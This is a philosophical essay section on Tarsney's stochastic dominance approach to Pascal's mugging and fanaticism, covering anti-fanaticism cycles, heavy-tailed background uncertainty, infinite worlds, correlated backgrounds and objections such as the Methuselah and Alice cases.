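Tarsney has since returned to both parts of the argument. In the 2020 paper's subtitle, he presented stochastic dominance as "a General Decision Theory". Tarsney (2025), a CV updated that August, gives the *Noûs* paper's subtitle as "Moral Decision-Making under Background Uncertainty". This subtitle mentions only moral decisions, so the paper's claim may be narrower.

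In the other paper, *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023, published in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* in 2025), Tarsney argues that a theory should not go further and require people to refuse long shots, at least not in every case. Anti-fanaticism is the view that rationality requires us to prefer some sure goods to any prize, however large, if its probability is small enough.

Tarsney first generalizes anti-fanaticism to cover realistic cases. A candidate already has some substantial chance of winning without a particular person's vote, as humanity does of surviving without a particular person's donation, and the vote or donation raises that chance slightly. People who dislike fanaticism will presumably want to resist it here too. A general anti-fanatic therefore holds that, for any two outcomes and however likely they were to begin with, some sure improvement is preferable to a small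 enough shift in probability from the worse outcome to the better one.

This leads to a cycle. Suppose the anti-fanatic would always rather save one more life for certain than shift a probability of one in ten billion. Suppose also that there are ten billion equally likely states, and that the initial prospect saves ten billion and one lives in every state. The first trade saves one more life in every state but loses ten billion and one lives in the first state. The anti-fanatic prefers this trade because the loss has a probability of only one in ten billion. The second trade does the same with the second state, and so on. After ten billion trades, every state has gained ten billion lives and lost ten billion and one. The anti-fanatic preferred each trade, but has gone from saving ten billion and one people for certain to saving ten billion.

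To avoid this, the anti-fanatic must reject at least one of three claims: that preferences should never run in a circle, that getting a better outcome for sure is preferable to getting a worse one for sure, or that every outcome could be improved. Tarsney thinks the first is the easiest to give up, because the cycles can be so long that nobody could exploit them in practice, but still considers giving it up a very serious drawback.

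The argument also shows that a bounded utility function, which lets an agent refuse the mugger in the simple case, may not do so in others. If the world is already very likely to turn out almost as well as the utility scale allows, saving one more life adds almost nothing to expected utility, and a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction can outweigh it.

Tarsney concludes that people who find fanaticism counterintuitive should favor a view that permits refusal without requiring it. Such a view leaves some pairs of options unranked, meaning that neither is preferred to the other and they need not be equally good. But a permissive view that allowed a person to have all of the anti-fanatic's preferences would run into the same cycle.

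The dominance theory avoids the cycle because it permits choices without ranking the options. But with a Laplace background and an interquartile range of 10^9, it permits each of the ten billion trades on its own, even though the starting prospect dominates the final one. An agent who foresees the whole sequence can treat it as a single choice, and the theory then forbids completing it. For an agent who meets the trades one at a time, Tarsney suggests a further rule that choosing an option commits the agent to ranking it at least as high as the one given up. After every trade but the last, the agent is committed to ranking their current prospect at least as high as the starting one, and therefore above the final one, so they must refuse the last trade.

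## Objections: is the background as assumed, and should it matter?

Tarsney's results assume that an agent's uncertainty about the rest of the world is wide, has large tails and is independent of the choice at hand. They also assume that this uncertainty is relevant to what the agent should do. Each assumption is open to dispute.

### Tails and spread

Tarsney gives three arguments that someone who cares about the total value of the world should have a background distribution with large tails. The first is that thinner tails would require a confidence that nobody's evidence supports. Far enough out, she would have to consider some total vastly more probable than one that is a single life worse, and she would have to be even more confident about totals further out. If anything, people should discriminate less between neighboring totals as the totals become more extreme.

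Tarsney illustrates this with totals of about minus 19 trillion, which are much too close to the center to show the problem. Under a normal distribution with an interquartile range of 10^9, one such total is only about 0.003 percent more probable than the next. Neighboring totals don't differ in probability by a factor of 2 until about 4 × 10^17 from the center. The argument still works, because dominance has to hold at every level, but it relies on our judgments about totals that are practically impossible under the normal distribution.

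The second argument comes from cosmology. Nobody knows of an upper limit on the size of the universe. If the universe is finite, weaker curvature of space means a larger universe. Tarsney takes a starting assumption from the cosmologists Vardanyan and colleagues, who treat every value of a standard curvature parameter between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The radius is proportional to one over the square root of this parameter, and the volume to the cube of the radius. The probability of a volume greater than V therefore falls as V^(−2/3), and the probability density as V^(−5/3). A thousandfold increase in volume divides the probability by only a hundred, so the tail is far heavier than exponential. Observations can't change this much, because we can't measure the difference between one very slight curvature and another.

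To get from the universe's size to its value, Tarsney assumes that larger universes are not much emptier than smaller ones and that average welfare could be either positive or negative. Both assumptions look safe. The background has a left tail because average welfare could be negative.

A tail this heavy also makes the expected size of the universe infinite. Since average welfare could be positive or negative, the expected total value is then undefined, and someone who simply maximizes it can't rank any two options. Wilkinson reaches a similar conclusion about the value of the future in *The unexpected value of the future*, and argues that expected value theory needs a strong extension to handle this. Tarsney's theory has an advantage here because dominance doesn't need an expected total.

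Tarsney's third argument is that people who are unsure which distribution is right should average the candidates, and the average inherits the heaviest tail among them. Any credence in a distribution with exponential or heavier tails is then enough, apart from some contrived exceptions. The amount of credence matters little. Suppose an agent is almost certain that the background is normal with standard deviation σ, but gives one chance in a million to a Laplace distribution with scale σ. The relative rate of change of her overall density never exceeds about 5.5/σ, compared with 1/σ for the Laplace distribution alone, so the range of payoffs over which a given bet is sure to dominate shrinks by less than a factor of six.

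One could still refuse to give the heavy-tailed distribution any credence. Wilkinson considers this response for the Pasadena game, a gamble with no expected value because the probability-weighted sums of its good and bad outcomes are both infinite. Ruling out a whole probability distribution is less clearly overconfident than ruling out any particular amount of future value. This weakens Tarsney's third argument on its own, but it does not affect the cosmological argument, which gives a specific reason to take a heavy-tailed distribution seriously.

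Tarsney's minimum interquartile range of 10^9 life equivalents is easier to defend. About 10^11 humans have lived so far, so the average value of their lives would need an interquartile range of only 0.01 life equivalents to give this figure. Probably more than 10^18 mammals and 10^21 vertebrates have lived too, and we can say very little about whether their lives were good on average. We know even less about life on other planets. The results of other people's choices add more uncertainty, which grows with the square root of the number of choices if they are independent.

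All of this assumes, as Tarsney acknowledges, that the agent can assign precise probabilities. Someone who doubts this might represent her uncertainty by a set of distributions and treat an option as dominant only if it dominates under all of them. A single normal distribution in the set could then remove the requirement to take an ordinary good bet. A commenter on the *Layman’s Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems with Stochastic Dominance* suggests that dominance under even one distribution in the set is some reason to choose the dominant option, since an independent background can only favor the option with the higher expected value. This would partly solve the problem, but it is a new principle, weaker and more disputable than the dominance requirement. It would also favor paying the mugger whenever the set included a wide enough background.

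### An infinite universe

The universe may well be infinite, and may contain infinite amounts of both good and bad. If so, one can't add a simple payoff to its total value as one would to a finite number. Tarsney admits he has little to say about this, but notes that dominance still gives some guidance if the agent thinks the universe might be finite. Suppose she assigns probability 0.45 to infinite positive value, 0.45 to infinite negative value and 0.1 to a finite universe, where one option yields 10 and the other 11. The second option dominates, so she can choose as if the universe were finite. Tarsney extends this to worlds with both infinite good and infinite bad by treating their value as incomparable with any finite value. Russell's revised definition of dominance can give a different verdict when values are infinite, but it agrees here because each infinite outcome of one option can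 be paired with an identical outcome of the other.

An agent who is certain that the universe is infinite needs a way to compare infinite worlds. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, defend a principle that almost all existing proposals accept, which is to add up the differences in value between two worlds person by person, or place by place. For example, in one world the first person has a value of 0 and everyone else has 1, while in another the first person has 1, the next two have 0 and everyone else has 1. The differences are −1, 1 and 1, followed by zeros, so the first world is better by 1 even though both contain infinite value. Under most proposals, we can therefore evaluate an action that affects only a finite part of an infinite universe as if only that part existed.

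This preserves ordinary moral reasoning but creates a problem for Tarsney's argument. Background uncertainty can make a gamble dominant because a bad result with a good background can leave the world as well off as a good result with a worse background. If two possible backgrounds differ by an infinite amount, or can't be compared at all, no number of lives saved will make up the difference, so uncertainty between them can't make any option dominant. Uncertainty about finite matters, such as the history of life on Earth, still can. If the better bet dominates under every hypothesis about the infinite remainder, it dominates overall. But then the tails have to come from uncertainty about the finite part, and the size of the universe is no longer a reason to expect them.

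Tarsney and Wilkinson also discuss a second principle, for uncertain prospects, which adds up the differences in expected value across people or places. When it applies to a finite offer, it ranks paying the mugger above refusing if paying has the higher expected value, so someone who relies on it to deal with infinite worlds has given up Tarsney's answer to Pascal's mugging.

### When the background depends on the same facts

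Tarsney's theorems require the background payoff to be independent of the simple payoff. Another example from the discussion of the *Layman's Summary* shows what can happen without independence. Let I be 0 or 1 with equal probability. The first option gives a person I, and the second gives the same person 0.5(1 − I), which is 0.5 when I is 0 and 0 when I is 1. The first option dominates. Now add a second person who receives I whichever option we choose. The total is 2I under the first option, so it is 0 or 2, and 0.5(1 + I) under the second, so it is 0.5 or 1. The second option is certain to total at least 0.5, while the first has only an even chance of doing so, and neither dominates. The dominance theory therefore permits the second option, even though it gives one person a worse prospect and nobody a better one.

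The commenter then adds a third option that gives I to each of three people. Its total of 3I dominates 2I. The theory now forbids the original first option but still permits 0.5(1 + I), which is worse for one person and better for nobody.

In this example the second person's payoff is perfectly correlated with the first person's. If the second person's payoff instead depended on a separate coin toss, the first option would still dominate. The example therefore doesn't contradict Tarsney's theorems. But it counts against the dominance theory as a complete account of what is permissible, since real backgrounds are often correlated with our options.

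Uncertainty about consciousness is a likely source of such correlation. If insects are conscious, helping them is worth more, and the value of the whole world is also different because it contains so many of them. Uncertainty about how much a chicken's or a human's life is worth has the same effect.

Some correlation is harmless. If the better bet dominates under each hypothesis about the shared fact, it also dominates overall, because its probability of reaching any level is an average over those hypotheses. Problems arise when the better option depends on which hypothesis is true. Suppose a donor can save one human life for certain or help many insects, and thinks insects are equally likely to be conscious or not. If they aren't, helping them is worthless and the background is a Laplace distribution with a scale of 10^9. If they are, the background's scale is 10^12. Helping the insects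 has the higher expected value if it would be worth more than two human lives if they are conscious. But the wider background spreads its probability a thousand times more thinly around the center, so a gain of the same size raises the chance of reaching a middling total by only a thousandth as much. Helping the insects therefore dominates only if it would be worth more than about 1,000 lives. If it would be worth between 2 and about 1,000, the theory permits either choice.

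If the background were independent and as wide as the narrower of these two, the cutoff would be almost exactly two lives. So the close agreement with expected value that Tarsney finds for ordinary bets may not hold for choices between helping different species, or for other choices that depend on the same uncertain facts as the value of the world at large.

### Distant galaxies and ancient Egyptians

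Even if the background is independent, wide and heavy-tailed, it seems odd that it should affect what we ought to do. Tarsney notes that whether someone must take a risk in a life-or-death situation can depend on beliefs about beings in distant galaxies whom nobody here can ever affect. Philosophers often raise the same objection with the example of ancient Egypt. How well off the Egyptians were seems irrelevant to a present choice, except as evidence about something that matters now.

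A commenter on the *Layman's Summary* adds that this undermines one of the attractions of utilitarianism, which is that adding up welfare lets us set aside people our choice doesn't affect. If those people matter after all, we have less reason to add. Another participant replies that we already have to worry about the remote effects of a butterfly's wings, so having to consider distant facts is nothing new. But the butterfly matters because of what it might cause, whereas the Egyptians would matter even though our choice makes no difference to them. The first commenter recognizes this distinction but is still willing to accept the conclusion, seeing no reason not to care about the whole distribution of value.

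Tarsney tries to make the dependence less strange with the example of Methuselah, the only sentient being who will ever exist. Methuselah's life has been neutral so far, and his one choice is between 100 years of happy life for certain and a 0.1 chance of 1,500 years, with none otherwise. The gamble offers 150 years in expectation, but Tarsney thinks Methuselah is free to choose either.

Now Methuselah gets a box that, after he chooses, will draw a number from a Laplace distribution centered on zero with a scale of 10,000 and add that many happy years to his total, or unhappy years if the number is negative. The sure option now gives him only a 50 percent chance of at least 100 happy years, while the gamble gives him about 50.2 percent. The gamble is also more likely to reach any other total, so he has no good reason left to refuse it. A scale of about 1,600 would have been enough to produce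 this result.

Tarsney then replaces Methuselah with Alice, a utilitarian who faces the same numbers, except that the years belong to other people and the rest of the universe takes the place of the box. It makes no difference to Alice whose years they are, so she should choose as Methuselah does. So should Bob, who has more varied reasons for action, as long as he can add them up on one scale.

I think many readers will find the case of the box persuasive and still hesitate over Alice.

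Methuselah will live through the combined total, but nobody lives through the sum of Alice's good deed and the welfare of distant galaxies. This difference doesn't matter to a utilitarian, because she wants the sum to be large. Someone who doesn't already care about the sum has less reason to accept Tarsney's step from Methuselah's case to Alice's.

It is also odd that Methuselah must gamble while the box is closed, even though he knows that opening it before choosing would remove the requirement. Whatever number he found, neither option would dominate, so he could take the 100 years. Tarsney could answer that planning to take the 100 years whatever the number is has exactly the same prospect as taking them with the box closed, so the gamble dominates that plan too. This answer works if Methuselah can settle on a plan in advance and keep to it.

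The demand that unaffected events should not matter also supports an argument for fanaticism. Suppose an agent must choose between keeping a wallet worth 0.01 life equivalents and taking a 10^−30 chance of a prize. If she had a Laplace background with an interquartile range above about 1.4 × 10^28, a large enough prize would make the long shot dominant, and she would have to take it. If the background must not affect the verdict, she must also take it without that background. The same reasoning works for any sure payoff and any probability above zero, because some background is always wide enough. So anyone who accepts the dominance requirement and holds that independent backgrounds are irrelevant has to accept fanaticism. The dominance theory can therefore offer a way to refuse the mugger only if unaffected events are allowed to matter. *Expected Value Fanaticism*, a guest essay on utilitarianism.net,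 discusses the theory alongside bounded utilities and the discounting of small probabilities.

Tarsney can reply that the demand is too strong in its general form, because it conflicts with dominance. Lauwers and Vallentyne describe two linked St. Petersburg games, in which each game pays its minimum exactly when the other does not. Suppose one person receives the first game whatever we do, and we choose which of the two a second person receives. The games have the same prospect, so if the first person is irrelevant, the choice should not matter. But giving both people the same game yields a total of 4, 8, 16 and so on, while giving them different games yields 6, 10, 18 and so on with the same probabilities, so dominance requires us to give them different games.

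This shows that unaffected people sometimes matter, but the case involves infinite expectations and a correlated background. A critic can demand only that unaffected people not matter when backgrounds are independent and have finite expectations, which is all the argument for fanaticism needs. Expected value theory meets this demand, but the dominance theory does not. We must then either let the Egyptians matter to our choices or pay the mugger.

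### Caring about the difference one makes

The *Layman's Summary* notes that Tarsney's argument may not apply to an agent who cares only about the difference she makes. She considers only the simple payoff and ignores the background value of the rest of the universe. If Alice wants to be sure of making a difference, she can provide the 100 years for certain, and no other option dominates that choice when judged only by the difference she makes.

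The drawback is that Alice picks an option that makes the world less likely to reach any given level of total value. She can't defend this by saying that she wants the world to go well. The problem is easier to see with many people like her. If 10,000 people each want to be sure of making a difference, and so provide 100 years for certain, they provide a million years between them. If they all take independent gambles instead, they can expect 1.5 million years, with a standard deviation of only 45,000, so they are almost certain to do more good.

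Most people care to some degree about the state of the world, but they also care about things like promises, friendships and their own projects. Tarsney argues that the results still apply to them. As long as these other considerations add to the total value of the world and belong to the simple payoff, the background remains as wide as before. If its interquartile range is 10^9 life equivalents, only a very extreme view would give an ordinary promise enough weight to matter by comparison.

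People who care only about their own village, family or life are a harder case, because their background is much narrower and may have limits. If there is a lowest possible background payoff, doing nothing guarantees at least that much, while a gamble that might make things worse does not, so the gamble can't dominate. Tarsney is inclined to think that even these people should not rule out any level of welfare, but he acknowledges that this is controversial and doesn't defend it. If he is right, their uncertainty is still large compared with most everyday stakes, and ordinary good bets remain close to mandatory.

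Caring about fewer people also makes it easier to refuse the mugger. If someone cares only about her own life, and her background uncertainty follows a Laplace distribution with an interquartile range of 10,000 happy days, she may rationally keep a wallet worth one happy day whenever her credence in the mugger's promise is below about 1.4 × 10^−4.
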